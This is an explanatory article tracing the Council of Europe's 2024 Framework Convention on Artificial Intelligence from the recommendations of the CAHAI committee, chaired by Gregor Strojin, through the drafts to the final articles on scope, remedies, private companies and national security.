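# From CAHAI under Gregor Strojin to the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

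## What CAHAI under Gregor Strojin recommended, 2019–2021

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that commits states to keeping the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), chaired by the Slovenian lawyer Gregor Strojin, laid the groundwork from 2019 to 2021 by examining whether such a treaty was feasible and what it should contain.

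### The Council of Europe and its committee

The Council of Europe dates from 1949 and is separate from the European Union. It has 46 member states, and had 47 until it expelled Russia in 2022. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces.

The Council of Europe makes binding rules mainly through treaties. The Committee of Ministers, its executive body, asks a committee of experts and officials to prepare a text. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, gives an opinion on the draft. The Committee of Ministers then adopts the treaty and opens it for signature. A state becomes a Party by ratifying the treaty, and it is not obliged to ratify one it has voted for or signed. States outside Europe can usually join if the Committee of Ministers invites them and the existing Parties agree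 unanimously. Two earlier treaties on technology, Convention 108 on personal data (1981) and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime (2001), gained Parties outside Europe.

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers created CAHAI to examine whether a legal framework for the development, design and application of AI was feasible and what its elements might be. The mandate required broad consultation and made the organisation's own standards in its three fields, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the starting point. It did not presuppose a treaty or authorise CAHAI to negotiate one.

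According to his profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Gregor Strojin*, Strojin has a master's degree in international and comparative law, worked at the Supreme Court of Slovenia from 2002, became State Secretary at the Ministry of Justice in 2018 and was elected CAHAI's chair in 2019. By June 2021 he was an adviser to the Supreme Court's president. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice had already adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in the courts in December 2018. Its five principles include respect for fundamental rights and control by the user. Strojin later listed the charter among the background documents in *AI Regulation* (2021), his slides for a conference at Bled in Slovenia. CAHAI's vice-chair was Peggy Valcke, a professor of law and technology at KU Leuven in Belgium.

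According to the membership list on the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page, the committee included government representatives of all 47 member states and of six observer states: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The European Union, UNESCO and the OECD also took part, as did technology companies, academics and civil society groups. New observers needed unanimous approval. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) records that the committee unanimously admitted two organisations in February 2021, but could not agree on a third and referred that application to the Committee of Ministers.

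Three working groups did most of the preparation. The policy development group, led by Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry and Zoltán Turbék of the Hungarian foreign ministry, worked on the feasibility study and later on impact assessment and AI in the public sector. The legal frameworks group, which Valcke co-chaired, began in February 2021 and prepared the elements of a binding text. The consultations and outreach group gathered the views of outside organisations. It had thirteen state representatives and ten other participants and observers. Its co-chairs were Victoria Alsina of Spain and Andrey Neznamov, a Russian researcher who also worked for the bank Sberbank.

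### The gaps in existing law

CAHAI began with a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The policy development group worked on the text through the autumn of 2020, and people other than officials took part. The Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis (2020) reported that its co-founder Eleftherios Chelioudakis had spent four months on the drafting. More than 200 people joined the online plenary of 15 to 17 December that adopted the study, according to the Council of Europe news item *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*.

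In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI said there was "no legal vacuum" around AI, because human rights treaties, data protection law and non-discrimination law already applied to it. In a survey of member states, only four reported laws on particular AI applications, such as the testing of self-driving cars, and two more were preparing some. CAHAI found four kinds of gaps in existing law.

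*Unspecific obligations.* Existing rights are broad, and their meaning for AI is often unclear. Everyone has the right to a fair trial, for example, but CAHAI thought the law should state that this includes a right to inspect and challenge AI-based evidence. Otherwise, judges in different countries might interpret the same right differently and protect people unequally. CAHAI proposed deriving narrower rights and duties from the broad ones. For instance, the right to non-discrimination would give developers and users a duty to look for unjust bias throughout a system's life and reduce it.

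No law explicitly and generally guaranteed human oversight, technical robustness, transparency or explainability. The closest was a right in Convention 108+, the 2018 update of the data protection treaty, to object to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But the update was not yet in force, and the right covers only personal data. CAHAI also warned that the right could become meaningless if an official made only a cursory check, perhaps under time pressure or with too little information.

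CAHAI considered the existing means of redress underdeveloped for systemic harm, such as damage to an election or to a country's institutions. A person whose human rights an AI system has violated can go to court, but systemic harm is harder to litigate because it falls on society as a whole. CAHAI wanted public oversight, with clear obligations on those who build and use AI systems.

AI systems and their effects cross borders, but the rules differed from state to state. CAHAI thought this harmed trade as well as rights, because buyers have less reason to trust a foreign product when there are no common standards. Small countries had a particular interest in common rules because they depend heavily on their neighbours' regulation.

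CAHAI based this diagnosis on legal texts and expert reports, and had hardly any court decisions to test it against. The European Court of Human Rights had decided no case specifically about AI, and CAHAI knew of none pending. The Court interprets the European Convention in the light of changing conditions, and CAHAI conceded that the Court might well find some of the missing rights in the existing articles on private life, expression and discrimination. CAHAI still argued that legal certainty should not have to wait for a suitable case to reach an overburdened court. This argument supports writing the rights down sooner, but it does not prove that the existing law would have failed.

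### Why a treaty, and which kind

CAHAI also had to explain why guidelines were not enough. Two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, had reviewed 116 documents on "ethical AI" for the committee. The documents shared general principles but differed sharply on how to put them into practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening the training data to auditors or something else. Compliance depended on the goodwill of organisations whose commercial interests could differ from those of the people affected. CAHAI also saw a risk that companies would use self-regulation to avoid binding rules. It objected to relying on soft law (rules without legal force) alone, without means of enforcement or accountability, but valued it as a supplement because governments can introduce and amend it quickly.

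CAHAI also considered amending existing treaties. An additional protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights could have affirmed new rights in the strongest form, but CAHAI thought it a poor place for detailed requirements. Convention 108+ already had a network of national data protection authorities, but its subject was too narrow to cover all the harms CAHAI had listed. A new treaty could cover the whole field, and PACE had called for a binding instrument in October 2020.

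A new treaty could be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. The two have the same legal nature and are equally binding on the states that ratify them. A convention typically regulates a subject in some detail and creates specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and general duties and leaves states a wide choice in how to carry them out. Ratifying a framework convention does not in itself give people rights they can invoke, so each state must first pass its own legislation.

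Three advantages of the framework form emerge from CAHAI's discussion:

- Broad principles might attract more states. CAHAI feared that governments would refuse to sign or ratify an overly prescriptive treaty, and that rigid rules, if widely accepted, would hold back useful research.
- The Parties could add detail later through protocols, once they agreed on it. The Council of Europe's biomedicine treaty, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, had grown in this way, with a later protocol on human cloning among others.
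- The treaty could still set common procedures, for example on safeguards, the exchange of information and the use of existing national regulators.

CAHAI noted that an ordinary convention, like a framework convention, could avoid excessive detail, and that concrete international rules would give more legal certainty and stronger protection to individuals. Under a framework convention, every protocol would need its own ratifications, and a treaty with several layers might be harder to comply with. In the end CAHAI recommended combining a binding general instrument, "i.e. a convention or framework convention", with binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors. It left open which of the two forms the general instrument should take.

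A companion guide for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), summarised the study's nine principles, from human dignity to the rule of law, and its finding that existing rules were inadequate. It put the conclusion more bluntly: "A new legal framework is needed." David Leslie sat on CAHAI's steering bureau for the United Kingdom, so the guide is a clear account of the committee's position but not an outside check on it.

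### The consultation and the Bled presentation

CAHAI consulted outside organisations on its ideas from 30 March to 9 May 2021. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) reports 260 responses to a questionnaire meant for institutions rather than individuals. Civil society sent 31% of them, governments and public bodies 28%, academics 20% and business 19%. Strojin praised the balance of the responses by category and geography, though the geographical balance was mainly within Europe, where 234 of the 260 respondents were based.

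Respondents favoured binding rules. In *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reported that 75% disagreed that self-regulation by companies works better than government regulation, and that 55% supported a full ban on AI systems proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy. Civil society groups had campaigned to raise participation, and respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures measure the views of interested organisations, not of the European public. ECNL reported 53% in favour of prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces and 25% against, but the consultations group read the results as showing no clear majority either way.

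Governments had meanwhile moved towards a treaty. Strojin told the consultations group in June that the foreign ministers had reaffirmed the direction of the work on 21 May, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) of the group's meeting. The ministers were aiming for a general binding instrument with broad principles, and sectoral instruments where necessary. The draft analysis of the consultation is dated 17 June, after the ministers had stated which form they preferred, but the responses could still inform the instrument's content.

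Strojin presented CAHAI's position at the Bled eConference on 28 June 2021. One slide, headed "No legal vacuum, but …", listed substantive and procedural gaps, uneven levels of protection, uncertainty for those who develop and use AI, and the limits of soft law. On another, Strojin called for a convention or framework convention that "should not be overly prescriptive", so that it would stay useful as the technology changed and leave room for beneficial innovation. The slides largely restate the Feasibility Study. They cite its chapters and reproduce its list of principles, and a sample slide on human dignity repeats its rights and obligations almost word for word. The slides are therefore good evidence of the case Strojin made publicly as chair, but they reveal little about any personal view on how strict the treaty should be.

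### The Elements paper

By then the legal frameworks group had compiled draft model provisions as a mock-up of a possible treaty. CAHAI's final document, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022; "the Elements paper"), instead outlined in numbered paragraphs what a treaty might contain. The committee adopted it at its sixth and last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, and sent it to the Committee of Ministers, whose deputies had it on their agenda for 16 February 2022. The Elements paper begins with an introduction, followed by nine chapters from the legal frameworks group on the binding instrument, including its scope and principles, risk classification, the public sector, democracy, legal safeguards, civil liability and supervision. Two chapters from the policy development group then cover impact assessment and further instruments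 for the public sector.

CAHAI mainly recommended drafting one "legally binding transversal instrument", a treaty that would apply across all sectors. More detailed instruments, binding or not, could follow for particular fields. The treaty would set basic principles and norms for public and private organisations, without technical specifications. Its requirements would be stricter for systems that posed greater risks. National defence was outside the Council of Europe's remit.

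The committee also wanted a text that states outside Europe could join. It argued that AI companies and researchers work across borders, and that a wider membership would give them a level playing field and make the treaty more effective. It pointed to the Budapest Convention, which then had 66 Parties, and Convention 108, which had 55. It also recommended that the drafters take account of work at the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union, whose Commission had proposed its own AI regulation in April 2021.

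CAHAI proposed a non-binding impact assessment model, HUDERIA, for judging an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Every system would undergo an initial review, but a full assessment would be mandatory only where there were clear and objective signs of risk. The assessors would then identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, examine who was responsible for managing them, and choose measures to reduce them. CAHAI considered this assessment part of the overall legal framework, though the model did not have to be part of the treaty.

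The Elements paper did not settle whether the treaty should be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. Its emphasis on general principles suited a framework convention. But CAHAI also leaned towards combining obligations on states with direct and concrete rights for individuals, "where feasible and necessary", and under the Feasibility Study's definitions such rights are characteristic of an ordinary convention. CAHAI firmly advised the negotiators to make the treaty binding and general, but gave them much less guidance on how far individuals should be able to rely on it themselves.

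## Which recommendations survived the negotiations, 2022–2024

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded CAHAI in January 2022 and negotiated the treaty. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider chaired it, and Strojin served as a vice-chair. According to the Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the Committee of Ministers took note of the Elements paper and instructed the CAI to draw up a framework convention. It wanted a binding text that would apply across sectors, contain "general common principles" and be "conducive to innovation". The Committee of Ministers thus followed CAHAI's main recommendation and chose between the two forms of treaty that CAHAI had left open. The titles of the first two drafts still had "Framework" in square brackets, which usually mark wording under negotiation.

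### The participants and the closed drafting group

All 46 member states took part, and the European Commission negotiated for the European Union. Eleven other states joined as observers: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also joined as observers. The CAI met in plenary ten times between April 2022 and March 2024.

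The negotiations started slowly because the EU was still negotiating its own AI Act. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute report that draws on interviews, found that the Commission deliberately delayed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023. In Hoxtell's account, the Commission and the United States then dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote.

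States wrote the text in a drafting group that excluded civil society and industry. In January 2023 the civil liberties organisation Statewatch relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had requested the exclusion to keep countries' positions from becoming public (*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the CAI had never formally decided on the exclusion, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision.

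Officials told Hoxtell that a drafting group limited to states would work faster and speak more candidly, since leaks of national positions had already complicated the talks. Observers could still attend the plenaries and comment on drafts, but they had little time to do so and could not consult their members about the drafting group's confidential documents. Civil society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary so that the CAI would acknowledge them. Hoxtell considers their exclusion from the drafting group contrary to the CAI's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

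The groups had some influence. Government officials said the groups' arguments had affected the wording of the treaty and especially of the Explanatory Report. Hoxtell credits the groups with the duty in Article 16 to assess risks and impacts. But CAHAI had recommended such assessments and the first draft already required them, so the groups may have done more to keep this duty in the treaty than to put it there.

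The dispute lasted until the end of the negotiations. The Council of Europe's report of the ninth plenary records a warning that the CAI had to finish at the tenth, in time for the organisation's 75th anniversary in May 2024. The CAI approved the text at the tenth plenary, which ended on 14 March. According to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions made a statement of concern about the treaty's content and how the CAI had examined it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, joined the statement, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, joined part of it. The CAI took note of the statement and sent the text to the Committee of Ministers.

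### The published drafts

Four drafts preceded the agreed text:

- The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bears the date 30 June 2022. It was a proposal by the chair for restricted circulation, and Statewatch published it in January 2023.
- The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) bears the date 6 January 2023, and the CAI released it that February.
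- The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed on 7 July 2023, after the first reading.
- The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 contained the results of the second reading, with many competing options in brackets.

The largest changes appeared in the July 2023 draft, which the chair prepared with the secretariat's help. He marked his own proposals, which the CAI had not yet discussed, with an asterisk. Most of the articles on scope, principles, remedies and safeguards were marked this way. The draft therefore shows what the chair thought the states might accept after a first reading, but not which states had objected to the earlier wording.

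Most changes cannot be traced to particular states because the negotiations were confidential. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, who compared the drafts in a December 2025 article, notes that the published plenary documents do not reveal national positions. This is normal for the Council of Europe, which in the 1960s rejected a proposal to publish its negotiating records and issued explanatory reports instead. Statewatch published a leaked collection of comments on the Zero Draft from September 2022, but the comments predate the readings in which the text changed most.

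According to Hoxtell's interviews, negotiators had to choose between a demanding treaty and one that many states would join, and most governments preferred wide membership. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted flexibility. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members could accept a looser text because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little force.

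### From the Elements paper to the final articles

The table compares the Elements paper's recommendations with the four drafts, identified by month, and with the treaty the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May 2024.

| CAHAI's recommendation | In the drafts | In the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| General principles, such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability | In every draft | Articles 7–12, in general terms |
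| Effective remedies | In every draft | Article 14, with qualifications |
| Notice that one is dealing with an AI system | A "right to know" until July 2023 | Article 15(2): Parties "seek to ensure" notice |
| Human review of decisions | A right in June 2022 and January 2023; a passing mention in December 2023 | Absent |
| Choice of dealing with a human | "Where appropriate", until July 2023 | Absent |
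| Public consultation | In every draft | Article 19 |
| Controlled testing environments | A duty until July 2023 | Article 13: Parties are "called upon" to enable them |
| National supervisory authorities | "Authorities" until January 2023, then "mechanisms" | Article 26 |
| A committee of the Parties | In every draft | Article 23, plus a reporting duty in Article 24 |
| Possible bans and moratoria | Some outright bans in June 2022; a power to ban until December 2023 | Article 16(4): a duty to assess the need |
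| Risk categories | June 2022 only | Absent; graduated measures in Articles 1(2) and 16(2) |
| Six definitions | Five until January 2023, then one | Article 2: "artificial intelligence system" only |
| Whistle-blower protection | December 2023 only, in brackets | Absent |
| A closer look at civil liability | "Legal liability" until January 2023 | Absent; "accountability and responsibility" in Article 9 |

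### The provisions that remained

The general principles survived best, but the duty to carry them out became looser. The Zero Draft required each Party to take the necessary measures "in its domestic legislation". Article 1(2) of the Convention allows "legislative, administrative or other measures", which a Party may "adopt or maintain". The Explanatory Report confirms that guidance without legal force can count and that existing laws may be enough, so a state whose measures already meet the obligations could ratify the Convention without passing a new law.

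Some principles also became weaker. Under the first three drafts, Parties had to ensure adequate requirements for safety, cybersecurity and robustness. Under Article 12 of the final text, they take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, which "could include" requirements on quality and security. Protecting the environment was a duty in the first two drafts, but the final text mentions it only in the preamble and as a subject for public consultation.

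Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only as far as a Party's international obligations already require them. Parties must also ensure that relevant information about certain AI systems is documented. Where affected people receive this information, it must be sufficient for them to contest a decision. An effective possibility of complaining to the competent authorities was added late in the negotiations, first appearing in brackets in December 2023.

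The Zero Draft gave any person "the right to know" that they were interacting with an AI system. The Consolidated Working Draft added an exception for cases where this was obvious. By December the right had become a duty on Parties to ensure notice, with two possible qualifications in brackets: "seek to" and "as appropriate for the context". The final Article 15(2) keeps both, so a Party must try to have people notified but need not guarantee notice in every case.

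Some of the convention's softer wording matches what CAHAI had recommended. CAHAI had proposed only encouraging states to set up controlled environments in which developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The first three drafts made these environments compulsory, but Article 13 of the final text returned to roughly what CAHAI had proposed. Under both the drafts and the final Article 19, states are to try to consult the public, much as CAHAI intended.

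The negotiators replaced the national supervisory authorities with "effective mechanisms" and dropped an early duty to have procedures for banning systems. But these mechanisms must still be independent and impartial, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Their task is also wider, since Article 26 covers all the obligations in the Convention, whereas the Zero Draft mentioned mainly the rules on risk assessment.

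The committee of the Parties that CAHAI recommended became the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. None of the four earlier drafts contained this reporting duty, so the final text is stronger than the drafts on follow-up.

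### Bans, definitions and individual rights

CAHAI had wanted the treaty to make it possible to ban or suspend AI systems that posed an "unacceptable risk" if nothing else could reduce the risk enough. It singled out some biometric systems and social scoring (rating people to decide their access to essential services) for attention, but did not call for an immediate ban on either. The Zero Draft went further. Article 13 contained the power CAHAI had proposed, and Article 14 banned certain practices outright, including harmful social scoring and public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions.

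The outright bans had been dropped by January 2023. The Revised Zero Draft allowed a ban only where the competent national authority considered it appropriate and necessary. The drafts of July and December 2023 still obliged states to create mechanisms for a ban or moratorium. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which went to PACE after the March plenary, required each Party only to "assess the need" for one. The final Article 16(4) keeps this rule for uses that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require the Party to have a procedure ready for banning them.

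CAHAI wanted six terms defined, and the first two drafts defined all of them except "unlawful harm". Since July 2023 the text has defined only "AI system", and the final version of that definition comes from the OECD. The removal of "AI provider" and "AI user", the terms for those who develop and use a system, was part of the wider dispute over private companies. The Explanatory Report says the drafters deliberately did not specify the activities in a system's lifecycle because they may change with the technology.

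The early drafts gave specific rights to "AI subjects", people whose rights or interests an AI system affected. Under the Zero Draft and the Revised Zero Draft, people had a right to human review when an AI system made or substantially informed a decision affecting their human rights. Someone refused a benefit because of a computer's assessment, for example, could have asked for an official to reconsider. The July draft replaced this right with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law. A phrase recognising the importance of human review appeared in December but is not in the final text. Article 15(1) now requires safeguards where a system "significantly impacts" human rights, and leaves other law to determine whether they include human review.

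CAHAI recommended whistle-blower protection, but the first three drafts left it out. It appeared in brackets as Article 19 of the December draft and was gone by March 2024. The brackets mean that the states had not agreed on it, but they do not show who supported or opposed it.

CAHAI had proposed only a closer examination of civil liability, the rules on who must pay compensation. It assumed that national law would generally cover the subject but was unsure whether the Parties needed a common approach. The Convention's first two drafts mentioned "legal liability" for unlawful harm, but from July 2023 the text referred only to "accountability and responsibility". The Convention therefore requires Parties to hold someone responsible but sets no common rule on compensation.

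### The rule on AI in the public sector

The rules for public authorities are the clearest example in the drafts of a specific rule becoming a general one. If a city had wanted to use software to select welfare recipients for fraud checks, Article 6(2) of the Zero Draft would have required the state to ensure that this use had "an appropriate legal basis". Someone would also have had to consider beforehand whether the software was necessary and whether its effects were proportionate to its purpose.

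These tests are familiar in human rights law, where a state must justify an interference with rights such as privacy. Stoyanova points out that the Zero Draft applied them to every use of AI in the public sector, as if each one were an interference. CAHAI's Elements paper had instead stressed that some public-sector systems pose no such risks and recommended judging systems case by case.

Article 5 of the Revised Zero Draft narrowed the rule to systems "substantially informing" a public authority's decisions, and required a justification only for an interference "resulting from" their use. The city could now have argued that its software merely produced a list and that officials made the real decisions. Stoyanova identifies two new thresholds: the system must have contributed to the decision, and the contribution must have been substantial. Article 7 kept a separate assessment of necessity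 and proportionality, but only for AI used in drawing up laws and policies on the roles of the government, the courts and other democratic institutions.

The Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023 dropped both provisions and instead required states to keep all AI activities compatible with their existing human rights obligations. Article 4 of the Convention contains much the same requirement. Stoyanova links the removal to the new approach to scope, but the negotiating documents contain no explanation.

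If the city were in a Council of Europe member state, the European Convention on Human Rights would still require a legal basis and a necessity test if the software interfered with private life. Article 16 of the new Convention adds risk management and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. The final text no longer includes a duty to justify the system in advance, even if no one has shown that it interferes with a right. This omission matters most for Parties outside Europe, which the European Convention does not bind.

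### Human rights duties and risk levels

CAHAI's Feasibility Study called for the law to specify what existing human rights require of AI, but not necessarily for new rights. The Explanatory Report states that the Convention creates no new human rights or human rights obligations, and Stoyanova concludes that the Convention does not specify what the existing ones require of AI. Article 4 requires states to respect obligations they already have, without explaining what those obligations mean for an AI system.

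Stoyanova finds the commentary on Article 4 of little help. The Explanatory Report calls the duty an "obligation of result", which suggests that a state breaches it whenever the required result does not occur. But before holding a state responsible for a harm, human rights courts ask whether it knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to act. Stoyanova infers that the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duty should be. The December draft referred in different places to "violations", "adverse impacts" and "unlawful harm", which is consistent with this inference but does not prove it.

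Stoyanova also criticizes the word "significantly". Human rights law requires a remedy for minor interferences as well as serious ones, while the Convention reserves some protections for significant effects. This threshold applies to the procedural safeguards in Article 15(1) and the documentation duty in Article 14(2), but not to the basic duty to provide remedies in Article 14(1).

Stoyanova thinks courts could use the general principles to work out what existing rights mean for AI. They might read the principle of human dignity and individual autonomy as supporting a right to refuse an automated decision in some situations. This would recover part of what the early drafts stated outright, but only if courts chose that reading.

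The Convention also omits the risk categories CAHAI had wanted, such as "low", "high" and "unacceptable" risk. Stoyanova argues that this omission need not mean weaker duties, and compares the Convention with the EU's AI Act. The Act reserves many of its requirements for "high-risk" systems and lists areas, such as asylum, in which systems may qualify. But a listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. An asylum authority could argue that its software only sorts files. The Convention has no high-risk category, and its general duties apply to any AI system within its scope.

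Categories can create loopholes, but a system classed as high-risk under the AI Act must meet detailed requirements. Under the Convention, each Party decides which measures suit the risk, so the strength of the duties depends on how Parties carry them out.

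## How the treaty treats private companies and national security

Article 3 of the Convention sets out whose use of AI the treaty covers. In a Council of Europe report of April 2024, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic parliamentarian who prepared PACE's opinion on the treaty, called it the most disputed provision of the negotiations. Article 3 gives states more freedom over private companies than over public authorities, and it exempts national security and national defence.

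### CAHAI's position

In the Elements paper, CAHAI recommended that the treaty's purpose, scope and fundamental principles apply "irrespective of whether" a public or a private actor was developing or using the AI system. It accepted that the treaty might need some exceptions but proposed none for companies.

CAHAI concluded that no Council of Europe instrument on AI could cover national defence, because the organisation's founding Statute places defence outside its remit. CAHAI took no position on national security or on "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military or security uses. It recommended that the negotiators consider both further and warned them of "possible difficulties".

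The treaty's lighter rule for companies therefore departs from CAHAI's advice, while its defence exemption follows it. CAHAI had left the national security question open, so the treaty's national security exemption does not override a CAHAI recommendation.

### Private companies in the drafts

The treaty binds states, so it can cover companies only by requiring states to regulate them. The first two drafts did this explicitly. Article 4 of the Zero Draft required states to apply the treaty to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", and Article 12 required them to impose duties on the providers and users of systems that posed significant risks.

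The Revised Zero Draft kept the clause on public and private actors and added a chapter on goods and services in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance. States would have had to ensure that AI use in these areas complied with existing human rights law, as far as that law required companies to respect human rights. They would also have had to give companies guidance on preventing harm.

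The Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023 no longer mentioned public or private actors in its scope article, and it no longer defined AI providers and users. The article covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever was responsible for it, so it still included companies implicitly.

By December the disagreement was visible in the text. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft offered three options:

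- Option A covered all AI activities that could interfere with the three values, without distinguishing between public and private actors.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. For other private bodies, states would only take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C had the same broad scope as Option A, but states would address the risks from private bodies "progressively".

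The European Commission reportedly disagreed with the United States, Canada and Japan in this dispute. This fits Hoxtell's finding that those three countries and the United Kingdom wanted flexibility. Ævarsdóttir's report mentions only "some negotiating States" that would not accept equal coverage.

According to Ævarsdóttir, the version sent out before the final plenary in March 2024 added options for states to opt out of covering companies. One of them set strict conditions and still required a state that opted out to take appropriate steps against the risks. She preferred Option A but would have accepted such a conditional opt-out, because the treaty would have applied fully to companies unless a state declared otherwise.

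The drafting group instead agreed that each Party would declare how it would deal with companies. Ævarsdóttir, who attended the plenaries but could not enter the drafting group, reported that this compromise reached the plenary too late for meaningful debate. The compromise also included the duty to report to the Conference of the Parties.

### National security in the drafts

The early drafts did not exempt national security. The Zero Draft excluded only defence. Its Article 8 allowed states to restrict certain rights of people affected by AI, such as the right to human review, in the interests of national security. Any restriction needed a basis in law and had to be necessary and proportionate. The treaty would therefore have applied to intelligence services, and the state would have had to justify restricting those rights.

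The July 2023 draft handled security and defence together. It allowed restrictions on the treaty's principles only where a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. Its scope article no longer excluded defence separately, but the exclusion returned in December.

The December draft contained four proposals on national security. Two exempted a Party from the treaty when it used AI to protect "essential" national security interests, provided it respected international law. Another preserved measures that a Party "determines are necessary", which would have left the judgement largely to the Party. The narrowest allowed a Party to restrict particular provisions, and only for activities necessary to protect essential security interests.

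The final wording is closest to the proposals for a full release, but it is looser. It leaves out "essential" and covers activities "related to" the protection of national security. The December wording applied the exemption only "if such activities are conducted" lawfully, so a Party whose intelligence service broke international law could arguably have lost it. The final text instead grants the exemption "with the understanding that" the activities are lawful, which makes that argument harder to make.

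### What Article 3 requires

Article 3(1)(a) of the Convention requires each Party to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The Explanatory Report defines public authorities broadly, from supranational bodies to municipalities, and includes private persons who exercise official powers. It also extends the duty to contractors and public procurement, so a government cannot avoid the rules by outsourcing the work.

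*Other private actors.* Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" from all other private AI activities, in keeping with the treaty's object and purpose. A Party can do this by taking "other appropriate measures" or by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's general obligations, principles, remedies and rules on risk management. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend the declaration at any time.

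According to the Explanatory Report, addressing a risk requires a Party to have measures in place, not just to acknowledge the risk. The Party need not pass a new law, since administrative or voluntary measures can be enough. The drafters expected that Parties that do not apply the treaty's rules to companies would develop their approaches over time. No Party may use this flexibility to limit its existing international human rights obligations.

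The two choices overlap because non-binding measures can count under the Convention generally, so even a Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies could rely partly on them. Its measures would still have to cover each subject in those chapters, including remedies, documentation and risk management. A Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" does not have to cover every subject.

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may do so voluntarily. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who carries it out, so it can include a company's work for an intelligence service. The treaty still covers dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes, and ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

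Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, the system should in principle comply with the treaty, including in how it was designed.

*Defence.* Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether, in words taken from the Statute. Other international law still applies to them.

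### One face-recognition system and three users

The treaty's research exemption applies while a company develops face-recognition software in its laboratory. The exemption may no longer apply if the company tests an unfinished version on unsuspecting passers-by, because the test could interfere with their privacy.

If a city hires a contractor to run AI software that identifies people banned from a municipal sports hall, the contractor acts for a public authority, so the Party must apply the whole treaty. The Party must have measures to assess and reduce the risks. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the Party must also ensure that the relevant information about it is documented. A visitor wrongly identified as banned must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

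A supermarket uses the same software to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff turn away an innocent customer after a false match. If the Party has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, its measures on documentation and complaints must cover this case too. If it has chosen other measures, it might rely on data protection law, official guidance or a voluntary code for retailers. These must address the risk, but the Convention does not guarantee this customer the same way to complain as the visitor to the sports hall.

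If an intelligence service uses the software at a railway station to find a suspected foreign agent, the Party need not apply the Framework Convention or report on this use. In a Council of Europe member state, the service must still justify any interference with travellers' privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the police later use the same cameras to catch pickpockets, the Framework Convention applies in full.

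### The criticism of the rule on companies

In March 2024, as the negotiations were ending, civil society organisations, academics and technology experts published an open letter asking the negotiating states and the EU to cover the public and private sectors equally. They warned, in a passage quoted by Ævarsdóttir, that leaving companies out would give them "a blank check". The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority, said that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the mandate to write one that applied across sectors.

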